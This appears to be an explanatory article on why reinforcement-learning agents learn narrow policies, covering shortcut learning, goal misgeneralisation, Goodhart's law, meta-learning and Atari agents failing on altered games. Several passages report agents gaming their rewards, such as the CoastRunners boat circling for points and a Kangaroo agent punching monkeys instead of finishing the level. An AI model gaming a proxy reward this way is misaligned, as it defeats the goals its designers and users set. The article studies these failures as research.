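# Why optimising for specific tasks produces narrow policies, and whether searching for learning algorithms avoids it

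## What is a narrow policy, and how can narrowness be measured?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated workshop, and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent so that later attempts earn more reward. This produces a policy, which is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed.

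A policy is narrow when its performance falls sharply on tasks that differ from the training tasks but require the same skill. A chess program that played much worse after someone repainted the board would be narrow, but one that cannot drive a car is not narrow for that reason, because driving takes a different skill. Policies often do well on the exact task that trained them and badly on slightly different ones. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) connects this partly with how the field evaluated policies. Much RL research scored a policy on the same environment that had trained it, and many of the resulting policies did badly on even slightly adjusted levels.

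One proposed remedy is to search for a learning algorithm that can master new tasks, rather than a policy that solves given ones. But this search also needs tasks to train on, and it may overfit to them however much computing power it has. To settle whether it does, researchers first need to specify what is overfitting and what it is overfitting to.

### Tasks and collections of tasks

A single task is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a distribution of starting states. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish), and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

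Generalisation only makes sense for a collection of tasks, so Kirk and colleagues add a context to this description: a seed, an identity number or a list of settings that determines which task the agent faces and stays constant during an episode. A task distribution is such a collection together with the frequency of each task in it. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games whose levels a program generates from seeds, the standard procedure is to train an agent on 200 fixed levels of a game and then test it on the full distribution of levels. The difference between the two scores is the generalisation gap:

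gap(π) = R(π, training tasks) − R(π, test tasks)

where R is the expected return, averaged over the tasks in the collection.

### The door on the right

Suppose an agent stands at a junction and earns a reward for reaching a door. In training, the door is always on the right, so the agent learns "always go right" and succeeds 100% of the time. In testing, a coin toss decides the side, and the agent succeeds 50% of the time, a gap of 50 percentage points.

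Another policy, "go to the door, wherever it is", would also have scored 100% in both training and the test. A training process that selects only on training scores can't distinguish between the two policies, because their scores are the same. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of a network's parameters both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the model's built-in biases and on chance factors such as its random starting weights.

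The gap has weaknesses as a measure of narrowness. A policy that picks a side at random scores 50% in both training and the test, so its gap is zero, although it reaches the door no more often than "always go right" does. Kirk and colleagues warn about this problem, and about test tasks that are easier or harder than the training tasks. They recommend looking at the test score first and treating the gap as a supplement. The gap also depends on the choice of test. If the door had always been on the left in the test, "always go right" would have had a gap of 100 points.

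Chance can also make a policy look better than it is. Reaching the door half the time looks like partial success, but the door has no effect on what this agent does. The same problem occurs in CoinRun, a Procgen platform game in which the agent must collect a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then moved it to random places. The agents generally still ran to the end. In a later experiment with the same design, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. Better dodging of monsters and lava could plausibly explain the difference. Langosco and colleagues measured their own base rate by making the coin invisible, which gives the score of a policy that ignores it.

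### Four explanations for a disappointing agent

"Always go right" can be a good policy for a robot that will work only in one building, where every door is on the right. Its failure elsewhere is intended specialisation. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues distinguish this from overfitting using a target distribution, the range of conditions in which the designer wants the system to work. Fitting customises a system to the target at the expense of everything outside it, while overfitting customises it to the evaluation at the expense of the target. One can tell which has happened by checking whether the failures lie inside the target. Someone must have stated the target beforehand, because a target redrawn after the failures could be made to exclude any of them.

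An agent overfits to training instances when it memorises them. For example, it might store "eleven steps, then right" for one training corridor and "six steps, then right" for another, then fail in a new corridor even though the door is still on the right. The sign of this kind of overfitting is failure on new instances that share every regularity of the training tasks. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such failures by training agents on starting positions from a limited number of random seeds and testing them on 100 others. In Acrobot, a simple control task, about ten training seeds were enough for good generalisation. In a task where agents had to throw an object into the correct one of five boxes, they still overfitted with 100 training seeds.

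They also tested for memorisation directly, by multiplying the rewards in different regions of the state space by random factors. In the pole-balancing task Cartpole, an agent with one training seed learned the random rewards. With 100 seeds there was too much to memorise, and the agent learned the true reward instead, as long as some of the true reward signal remained.

A shortcut is a cue, such as "right" in the door example, that predicts reward during training but is not what the task is about. An agent that relies on it will succeed in new corridors from the training distribution and fail when the door is not on the right. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, showed the same problem in image classification. In their training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right.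 The trained network classified new images with the same layout well, but fell to random guessing when the positions no longer matched the shapes. An ordinary test on held-out data therefore detects a memorised rule but not a shortcut, which shows up only when the test breaks the link between the cue and the task. Geirhos and colleagues concede that people decide which rule is the intended one. People would choose shape in this example, but nothing in the training images favours shape over position.

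An agent may also fail an altered test because it can no longer act competently, so it helps to watch its behaviour as well as its score. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert bot that did so. With its view flipped upside down, the agent got stuck. When the bot visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around obstacles and collected one negative reward after another. Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation only for the second kind of failure, in which the agent remains capable but pursues the wrong goal.

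The remaining possibility is that the policy succeeds at a badly chosen reward. Suppose the designer rewards the agent for touching the door handle, and the agent learns to rattle the handle without ever going through the door. If the door is moved to the left, the agent rattles the handle there, so the generalisation gap is zero even though the policy is useless. The standard real example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and rammed other boats, but scored on average 20% more than human players without needing to finish the race. DeepMind (2020) explains that the reward for intermediate steps had changed which policy was optimal.

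In CoastRunners, the agent earned a high reward while misbehaving, and the problem was visible on the training course. When an agent learns a shortcut, the reward function is sound, and the agent's reward drops when the test changes. The two problems need different fixes. Training with doors in varied positions would break the habit of going right, but an agent rewarded for rattling handles would just learn to find more handles.

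### Choosing the test

The easiest test uses unseen instances of the same kind. Kirk and colleagues distinguish training on a single level, on a small set of levels, and on the whole distribution except for some held-out levels. They consider the last a weak test that checks for little beyond memorisation. New levels also cannot always show what a policy has learned. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun with the coin at the far right of every level, so no number of new levels would distinguish a policy that seeks the coin from one that runs right.

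Altered versions of a task avoid this problem, provided that the researcher can control what changes. The researcher can vary a setting such as the width of a corridor, testing values inside the training range (interpolation) or beyond it (extrapolation), or can combine familiar values in unfamiliar ways. For example, an agent that has met red doors on the right and blue doors on the left could be tested with a red door on the left. Altering the task is the most direct test of narrowness because the researcher changes one thing and keeps the required skill constant. Whether the skill has stayed constant is a judgement, and people may disagree about it when the task is more complicated than this example.

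Failure on a wholly new task is harder to interpret. If an agent that reaches doors cannot open a safe, it lacks a skill, but that is little evidence about how it learned to reach doors. It is also unreasonable to expect immediate success on every task. According to *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025), an agent cannot generalise from a few contexts without practice unless the tasks share enough structure or it has prior information.

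A fairer test therefore allows some practice and measures the result. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes policies that are robust to variation from policies that adapt to it, and a test without practice can miss the difference. Suppose the door is now the same colour as the wall, so the agent cannot see it in advance. A coin toss decides whether the door is on the left or right, and it stays there for ten attempts. An agent that always goes right succeeds 50% of the time on average. An agent that tries one side and switches if it hits a wall has the same 50% chance on the first attempt but always succeeds after that, so it averages 95%.

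Researchers have to fix the amount of practice a learner gets before they score it. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual test, in which the learner gets K rounds of experience on each unseen task before scoring. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking account of its built-in knowledge and experience. It argues that a designer who can give a system unlimited amounts of either can make it highly skilled at any number of tasks, even if it hardly generalises. A score after practice is therefore most informative when compared with the score of a learner that started from scratch and had the same practice.

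### Inner and outer loops

The agent that switches sides improves during its ten attempts. That process, in which a learner gets better at one task, is the inner loop. But the switching rule must have come from somewhere. Perhaps a programmer wrote it. Or perhaps another process tried out many rules in many corridors and kept the ones that led to quick improvement. A process that changes the learner according to how well its inner loops went is an outer loop. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives its steps: sample a task from the task distribution, run the inner loop on it, and alter the learning algorithm so that it produces better policies. In symbols, close to those of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026):

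inner loop: θᵢ(ω) = the θ that minimises the training loss on task i, given ω

outer loop: ω* = the ω that minimises the test loss of θᵢ(ω), averaged over the tasks

Here θ stands for the parameters the learner adjusts for one task, and ω stands for whatever the outer loop controls, such as the learner's starting weights or its update rule (the formula that turns experience into changes to θ).

The outer loop adds a new way to overfit. Whiteson and colleagues give an extreme example, a "learning algorithm" for the benchmark Mountain Car that contains the optimal policy from the start. It outperforms every algorithm that has to learn, even though it learns nothing itself. The remedy is to hold some tasks out of the search and test the algorithm on them. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this split in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* with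 a search for a loss function, the formula that measures an image classifier's errors during training. The search uses feedback from two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (the meta-training tasks), and the finished formula is then used to train a classifier on a third, CIFAR-100 (the meta-test task). Goldie, Wang and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks for algorithm discovery because they generally score an algorithm on the same problems the search used to develop it.

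"Avoids overfitting" can therefore mean three different things.

| Level | What "avoids overfitting" means | How the door-finder could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| One task | The policy works on unseen instances of the task | It has memorised its training corridors |
| A family of tasks | The learner, after practice, masters unseen tasks from the same family | It has stored the side of each training door and does not search in a new corridor |
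| Tasks outside the family | The learner, after practice, masters tasks of a kind absent from its training | It searches left and right, but the door is in the ceiling |

Whiteson and colleagues' terms for roughly these failures are data overfitting, environment overfitting and uncertainty overfitting. The last applies when the designer's collection of tasks only approximates the real target.

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, analyses the lower two rows of the table mathematically. For a family of tasks, the gap is the learner's average return on its training tasks minus its expected return on new tasks from the same distribution. For tasks outside the family, the gap is calculated the same way, but the new tasks come from a different distribution. Liu derives an upper limit on this second gap. One term in the limit measures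 how much the two distributions differ in their starting states, dynamics and rewards. The number of training tasks does not appear in that term, so training on more corridors with doors on the left and right cannot by itself make the limit tight for corridors with doors in the ceiling. The limit does not prove that any actual learner does so badly.

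## Why does optimising hard for one task produce a narrow policy?

Training compares policies only by the reward they earn on the training tasks. A policy can therefore become narrow without losing any reward, and sometimes narrowing increases its reward. This happens for several reasons, which often occur together but need different solutions.

### Memorised moves

The Arcade Learning Environment is a platform for training agents to play dozens of Atari 2600 games. In its original form it is deterministic, meaning that each game starts in the same state and the same sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome. A fixed list of joystick moves can therefore reach any score that a skilled player can. A policy that plays back the best such list, without any input from the screen, is optimal.

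In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues tested an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this. It keeps a tree of the action sequences it has tried and follows the best one so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. After 50 million frames of play, it averaged 6,909 points in Asterix. A deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate the value of each action from the screen, averaged 3,501. The Brute also outscored DQN in Space Invaders but did far worse in the other three games. In an earlier comparison under a different protocol, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

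Machado and colleagues made exact playback unreliable by introducing "sticky actions", which give the environment a 25% chance at every step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a list changes action 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When they retrained the agents under these conditions, the Brute averaged 308 points in Asterix, while DQN averaged 3,123. Randomising only the starting position is less effective, because the rest of the game stays deterministic and methods like the Brute still perform well. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for RL research, reports that sticky actions typically lower scores but that agents still learn. The framework turns them on by default.

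Sticky actions force a policy to react to what happens in the game, but they don't affect which features of the screen it reacts to.

### Ties at the top score

The door example showed that "always go right" and "go to the door" can have the same training score. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in which the agent does look at its surroundings. The agent starts at the end of one arm of a cross and has to move to the centre. There are four training tasks, each with its own starting arm and background colour. The agent can choose its move by its position or by the colour, and both rules solve all four tasks. The paper's agent, trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, learned all four tasks perfectly but failed to generalise to a new background colour.

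More training on the same four tasks would not fix this, because both rules already earn the maximum reward. As with the doors, which rule the network learns depends on its biases and on chance. The background colour fills much of the image, so it is plausibly an easier cue to learn than the position of a small circle.

One fix is to change the learner's biases, for example by using a network that discards colour. Another is to change the training tasks so that the shortcut loses reward. If each arm appeared with every colour, an agent that relied on colour would fail in training. Both fixes require someone to guess which cue the agent will misuse. This is easy in a world with one circle and four colours, but much harder in a realistic one.

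### A shrinking supply of experience

In RL, the policy also determines what data the agent gets. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly in the direction that raises expected reward, make this explicit:

gradient of expected return ∝ Σₛ d(s) Σₐ Q(s, a) ∇π(a|s)

Here d(s) is how often the current policy visits state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in that state. A state the policy never visits has d(s) = 0 and contributes nothing. As the policy improves, it heads more directly for the reward and visits fewer kinds of state, so it stops learning about the rest.

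*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrates the effect on a 5 × 5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner and has to reach the next corner along the same edge. The best route is four moves to the right, so a perfect training score depends on the policy's choice in only four squares. The policy can choose any of four actions in each of the other 20 squares (excluding the goal), so 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, different policies get the same perfect score. Many of them would never reach the goal if they started somewhere else.

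Jiang and colleagues compared two learners that differed only in how they explored. One usually took the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes a random one. The other added a bonus to actions it had seldom tried:

score of action a in state s = Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a))

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) counts how often the agent has taken that action there, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Both learners quickly became optimal in training. When the agent had to start from a different corner, only the learner with the bonus reliably found the best route. Both stored their estimates in a plain table with no neural network, so a network's poor grasp of images cannot explain the difference.

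Narrower experience also makes shortcuts more reliable. While the agent in the cross is still wandering, it sees the same background colour from several arms, so the colour is a poor guide to where to go. Once it has learned to go straight to the centre, it sees each colour from only one arm, so colour now predicts the right action perfectly.

Weltevrede and colleagues found that avoiding a narrow policy depends on the kind of exploration, not just the amount. They used Four Rooms, a small grid world in which the doorways, the goal and the agent's starting position vary, with 200 layouts for training and 200 for testing. Agents that kept exploring throughout training covered more of the possible states and actions, but generalised worse than agents trained with Explore-Go. Explore-Go begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps, then treats wherever the agent ends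 up as the start of the task and trains only on what follows. Explore-Go also enabled the agent in the cross to cope with new colours.

Weltevrede and colleagues attribute the difference to the accuracy of the agent's value estimates. A learner like DQN estimates the value of an action partly from its estimate for the next state. After an exploratory action, the next state is often unfamiliar too, so that estimate is also unreliable, and fitting wrong values can introduce new false cues. Explore-Go avoids much of this because the agent then practises solving the task from the unfamiliar state. Their measurements fit this explanation, but they concede that the experiments do not fully isolate it. Most of their tasks also involve reaching a particular place.

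### Common strategies crowd out rare ones

Even among strategies that are equally right and that the agent has tried, training by policy gradient favours whichever is already common. Suppose a policy chooses between strategies A and B, which both solve the task and earn a reward of 1, and strategy C, which fails and earns 0. It starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The policy is a softmax, which means that it stores a number zᵢ (a logit) for each strategy and chooses strategy i with probability

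πᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The expected reward is J = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and its gradient with respect to each logit is πᵢ(rᵢ − J), where rᵢ is the strategy's reward:

- A: 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.20
- B: 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.04
- C: 0.4 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.24

A and B both beat the average by 0.4, but A gets five times the push because the policy chooses it five times as often. A step of size one raises A's logit by 0.16 more than B's, so the ratio of their probabilities grows from 5 to 5 × exp(0.16), or about 5.9. Repeating the step gives:

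| Steps | A | B | C | Success rate | A:B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 60% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.593 | 0.101 | 0.306 | 69% | 5.9 |
| 5 | 0.798 | 0.083 | 0.119 | 88% | 9.6 |
| 10 | 0.875 | 0.065 | 0.060 | 94% | 13.5 |

B's logit rises at every step, but B's probability falls after the first step because A's logit rises faster and the probabilities must add up to one.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derive the same drift for a method widely used to train language models, which samples a group of answers to each question and rewards each answer relative to the group's average. They show that the expected change in the log of the ratio of the two probabilities is proportional to their difference, so the drift speeds up as the gap widens. They also prove that a policy that always gives one correct answer, a policy that spreads its choices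 evenly over all correct answers, and any mixture in between are all optimal, so which of these policies the model learns depends on the dynamics of training.

The table assumes exact gradients. Real training estimates them from samples, which puts rare strategies at a further disadvantage. If the learner samples 16 attempts per batch, a strategy with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of batches, and those batches don't reinforce it. Chance can also determine which strategy dominates. In a simulation by Lochab and colleagues, all correct answers started out equally likely, and training amplified whichever one happened to be sampled most until the policy collapsed onto it.

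None of this lowers the score while A works. But if the test task blocked A, the policy after ten steps would succeed 6.5% of the time, compared with 10% before training and 50% for a policy that divided its choices equally between A and B. Lochab and colleagues prove that an equal split is the best protection when a change may disable any of the correct answers, up to a limited number. Their result treats all correct answers as equally valuable and equally vulnerable to the change. If A were known to work under more conditions than B, concentrating on A would be sensible. Narrowing also occurs outside toy examples. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that training a language model on mathematics cut its average number of distinct solution routes per question from 3.24 to 2.66.

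Preventing the drift towards a narrow policy requires changing the objective, because optimising the same objective better only continues it. Lochab and colleagues penalise an uneven spread of probability over the correct answers, which shifts reinforcement towards the rare ones. A more common penalty discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point, but theorists disagree on how well it works. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model, a policy trained without this penalty collapses onto the valid strategies that were most probable at the start, while even a vanishingly small penalty keeps the surviving strategies in their original proportions. However, their proof assumes smooth training with exact gradients. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that even with this penalty, correct answers that were more probable at the start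 are more likely to gain probability.

### The best policy in training can be a bad bet

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that a policy can be optimal in every training task and still be the wrong choice for new tasks from the same distribution. In its example, a robot that feeds otters has to find the otter enclosure in each zoo it visits. It can look through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map at the entrance. With enough practice it learns to read every training map correctly, so training favours map-reading, which works 100% of the time there. If the robot then misreads 20% of new maps, it would have done better to look through the windows.

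The colour rule in the cross had the same training score as a better rule, but in the zoo the policy that generalises better has a lower training score. Stronger optimisation is therefore more likely to remove it.

To describe the problem formally, Ghosh and colleagues start from what the agent cannot know. After training on a limited set of tasks D, many environments M remain consistent with everything it has seen. One of them is the real one, and its expected return at test time is an average over all of them, weighted by how probable each is given the training data:

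expected test return of π = Σ_M P(M | D) × (return of π in M)

If the agent's prior beliefs about possible environments are right, this is exactly the return it would get in a game where each episode takes place in a randomly drawn environment and the agent is never told which one. Such a game is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a task in which the agent cannot see the full state. Ghosh and colleagues call this one the epistemic POMDP, because the agent's lack of knowledge hides the state. The map shows exactly where the otters are, but a robot that can't reliably read it is in much the same position as one with no map.

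The best policy for a POMDP generally needs a memory, and Ghosh and colleagues show why with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label. If it is wrong, it loses a point and guesses again at the same picture, until it guesses correctly or has made 20 guesses. Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures. The agent can learn the label of each training picture, so the optimal policy in training gives one fixed answer per picture. On a new picture, the agent either gets the answer right at once or repeats the same wrong answer until it runs out of guesses.

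Suppose the first guess is wrong for 10% of new pictures, and that the agent's second choice is then always right. The average cost per picture depends on what the agent does after a mistake:

- Repeating the guess costs 0.10 × 20 = 2 points.
- Switching to the second choice costs 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 points.
- An agent without memory does best to guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square root of how likely each label is. With labels that are 90% and 10% likely, it guesses them 75% and 25% of the time and loses about 0.6 points.

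All three policies could use the same image classifier, so the twentyfold difference between repeating and switching comes entirely from what the policy does after a wrong guess. In the actual experiment, three versions of the agent performed equally well in training, but the plain DQN version also did worse on test pictures than one that guessed randomly after its first mistake and one that worked by elimination.

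Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal in almost every plausible environment and still do worse than acting at random. Suppose there is a 99% chance that every press of a button earns 1 point and a 1% chance that every press loses 200, while not pressing earns nothing. Always pressing is the best policy in the likely environment, but its expected return over both is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01 points per step. Pressing at random half the time loses half as much on average, and never pressing loses nothing.

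The solution is to train the policy to account for its uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on different, overlapping samples of the training levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and combined them so that an action stays available if any of the four gives it a high probability. On unseen levels of four Procgen games, the combined policy scored higher than PPO in three and matched it in the fourth. Simply adding randomness to a policy doesn't achieve the same thing, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation. Memory is a more general solution. An agent that remembers which labels it has ruled out gets better at the task during the episode, so process of elimination is a very simple inner loop.

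### Rewards that only approximate the goal

In the cases so far, the reward measured the goal well, and problems began when the task changed. Goodhart's law describes a different problem, in which a measure that tracks a goal well tends to stop doing so once people or machines optimise for it. Optimising hard for such a proxy can worsen performance on the goal even on the training task.

Suppose a delivery robot's owner values both the number of parcels it delivers per hour, x, and the care it takes with them, y, so that the true value is x + y. The reward counts only x. The robot can offer at most 2 units of care, and speed and care together must satisfy 2x + y ≤ 8. It starts with x = 0 and y = 1. At first it can speed up without taking less care, and when x reaches 3.5 the true value has risen from 1 to 4.5. Beyond that point, it can only go faster by taking less care. At x = 4, the reward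 is at its maximum, but y has fallen to 0 and the true value to 4.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the general case with the same geometry. It represents a policy as a point in a many-sided solid, with coordinates given by how often the policy takes each action in each state. A reward function is a direction, and training moves the point in the direction of the proxy reward. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true return almost always improves at first. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it has to slide along that face, and this new direction can lower the true return while still raising the proxy.

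They also measured how often this happens in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. For each environment they drew a true reward at random and blended it with a second random reward to make ten proxies. They then increased the optimisation pressure on each proxy by weakening a term that kept the policy random. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on the environments and settings they chose, so it doesn't estimate how often real systems fail this way, but the experiments do show that the effect can occur in environments that weren't designed to produce it.

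All overfitting could be described as Goodhart's law, since a training score is a proxy for performance on unseen tasks, but more varied training tasks would not help either the delivery robot or the agent that rattles door handles. Correcting the reward or stopping optimisation early would help. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward, and a training method that maximises the worst case when the true reward is uncertain. Any such guarantee depends on an assumption about how far the proxy is from the goal.

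### What if the task never changes?

Narrowness may not matter to someone who needs a machine for one fixed job. Jiang and colleagues point out that exploration in a single fixed environment can only help with decisions in that environment, so the agent has no reason to learn about others. Ghosh and colleagues accept that an agent should follow a single policy if that policy is optimal in every environment it might plausibly face. Breadth can also lower performance. Machado and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone in which agents trained with random disturbances scored lower than memorising agents in the undisturbed games, but higher once there was noise.

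Whether the robot should read the map or look through windows depends on how often it visits new zoos. Map-reading succeeds in 100% of familiar zoos and, on the assumption above, 80% of new ones, while looking through windows succeeds in 95% of both. If a fraction q of the robot's visits are to new zoos, map-reading succeeds 100 − 20q percent of the time, which is better than 95% when q is below one quarter.

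The objection assumes that the task stays the same, which is hard to ensure outside an emulator. Machado and colleagues note that in most problems of interest it is difficult or impossible to reproduce an exact sequence of states and actions. The agent's own mistakes also create variety. Jiang and colleagues observe that agents often end up in poor positions that they rarely visited in training, and an agent that has practised only the ideal route has not learned how to get back to it. Even rare changes can matter a lot, as with the button that loses the agent 200 points one time in a hundred. Keeping the task fixed also doesn't prevent problems from a bad proxy, since the delivery robot becomes careless even on its usual round.

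## How do trained game players fail when the game is changed?

An Atari game normally stays the same from training to testing, so a high score shows only that the agent can play that one version. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse and Blüml (2025) took agents trained only on the original games and tested them, without further training, on altered versions, most of them easier. Many failed. Some couldn't cross a road after all the traffic had stopped, and others couldn't return the ball in Pong when their opponent was easier to beat.

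### Rewriting the console's memory

The source code of Atari games isn't openly available, so HackAtari, the tool behind these tests, alters the games by changing numbers in the console's working memory as they run. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) give the example of Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Memory cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, so writing zero into each turns every car black. Other cells control the cars' movement, and writing the same number into all of them makes the cars drive in line.

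Pong takes more work, because the game keeps the position of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells, 21 and 50. The game overwrites cell 50 at every step, so only a change to cell 21 moves the paddle. The "lazy enemy" version makes the opponent stand still from when it hits the ball until the agent hits it back. HackAtari compares the ball's last two positions to see which way it is travelling. While the ball is heading for the agent, HackAtari keeps writing the opponent's old position back into memory.

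Easier versions of a game are a more informative test than harder ones. If an agent scores lower in a harder game, the difficulty alone could explain the drop, but it can't explain a drop after the enemies are removed. A few alterations do make a game harder. When Delfosse and colleagues disabled one of the player's arms in Boxing, human players' scores fell too.

### How far the scores fell

Delfosse and Blüml tested six algorithms: DQN, three of its relatives (C51, i-DQN and MDQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of a game at once. They used 32 altered versions of 17 games. PPO scored higher than in the original game in six of these versions and lower in 26, and in 18 it lost more than half of its score.

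They also recruited 160 people online and gave each of them one of 15 games. The volunteers practised for up to 15 minutes, played the original for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15 more, with a bonus for good scores. From the original to the altered version, their average score rose in 13 of the 15 games, while PPO's fell in 14. The exception was Bowling, where PPO's score rose from 67 to 80, but random play earned about 90 in the altered version.

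| Game and change | PPO: original → altered | People: original → altered | Random play, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | −15 → −12 | −21 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 31 → 8 | 18 → 36 | 1 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 13,525 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 | 0 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 391 → 4 | 8 → 10 | 1 |
| Frostbite, repositioned ice floes | 301 → 9 | 1,373 → 7,540 | 8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 997 → 674 | 202 |

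The volunteers mostly played the original games much worse than PPO did. Changing the games lowered PPO's performance to roughly their level in Pong and to about the level of random play in Kangaroo and Frostbite.

The comparison favours people in two ways. They always played the altered version last, so practice may account for some of their improvement. They could also learn during those 15 minutes, whereas the agents' parameters stayed fixed. Many of the averages are uncertain because only about ten people played each game. The human scores are good evidence that the altered games are playable and usually no harder, but they don't measure how much better people are at learning than the agents.

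In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) point out that edits to memory mostly remove things from a game, such as the monkeys in Kangaroo. They therefore rebuilt more than 45 Atari games as new programs, so that they could also make changes such as moving the ladders. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rebuilt games again mostly scored lower when the game changed. Delfosse led both projects, so this isn't an independent replication. Some of the new changes are also poor tests of narrowness. If a bonus becomes a penalty, no player can know this without trying it, so we should expect a lower score at first.

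### Copying the opponent in Pong

In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can do well by keeping its own paddle level with the opponent's. In the lazy version, the opponent's paddle stops following the ball whenever the ball is coming towards the agent, which is when the agent needs to know where the ball is.

In experiments by Delfosse and colleagues in 2024, agents trained with PPO won the original game by 16.0 points on average and lost the lazy version by 12.6. An agent trained on the lazy version from the start won it by 18.1, so the change hadn't made the game harder to win. Delfosse's group had earlier found that hiding the opponent also left agents unable to catch the ball. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect an agent's decision, don't reveal the problem, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as they would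 for an agent that tracked the ball properly and merely took its opponent into account.

Delfosse and Blüml also tested an agent that received a list of the objects' properties instead of the screen image. Its score still fell from 19 to −20, so difficulty finding the ball among the pixels can't fully explain the failure. The agent had learned to follow the opponent instead of the ball. A motionless opponent is an unusual input and may have disrupted the network in other ways, but the agents also failed when the opponent was hidden, which supports the same explanation.

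### Nothing left to punch in Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders to rescue a young kangaroo while monkeys attack and coconuts fall. The game also gives points for punching monkeys, and an agent can earn more this way than by completing the rescue. The altered version has no monkeys or coconuts, so the way up is safe. People scored about five times as much as before, while PPO scored nothing.

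Removing the monkeys took away a source of points and left the agent with a task it had never learned. Delfosse and colleagues explain that PPO had received no reward for reaching the end of the level during training, so training hadn't reinforced that behaviour. The immediate cause of the failure is therefore missing experience, which the game's scoring helps to explain. This makes Kangaroo more like the boat race in CoastRunners than like Pong.

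Unlike in Pong, training on the altered version didn't help. PPO still scored zero, as did random play, which suggests that the agent never reached the first reward and so had nothing to learn from. PPO also scored zero in Donkey Kong without its barrels, with or without training on the new version, while people reached 50,000 points. A failure to transfer a skill can't fully explain the zeros in these two games, because PPO didn't learn the skill when it trained on the altered games either.

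### New colours and new mazes

Changing only the colours gives a clearer test of perception. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Turning all the bricks red hardly affected PPO, which scored 413 instead of 391. Turning the paddle and ball red reduced its score to 4. The ball moved as before, so the agent's skill at returning it should still have worked.

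Agents that saw the objects as simple masks, without their original colours, were almost unaffected. One scored 259 before the change and 256 after it. In Boxing, an agent without masks fell from 99 to −1 when the player turned red, while an agent with the same kind of masks stayed at 96. All of these agents were trained with PPO but received different input, so perception is the likely cause of the drop.

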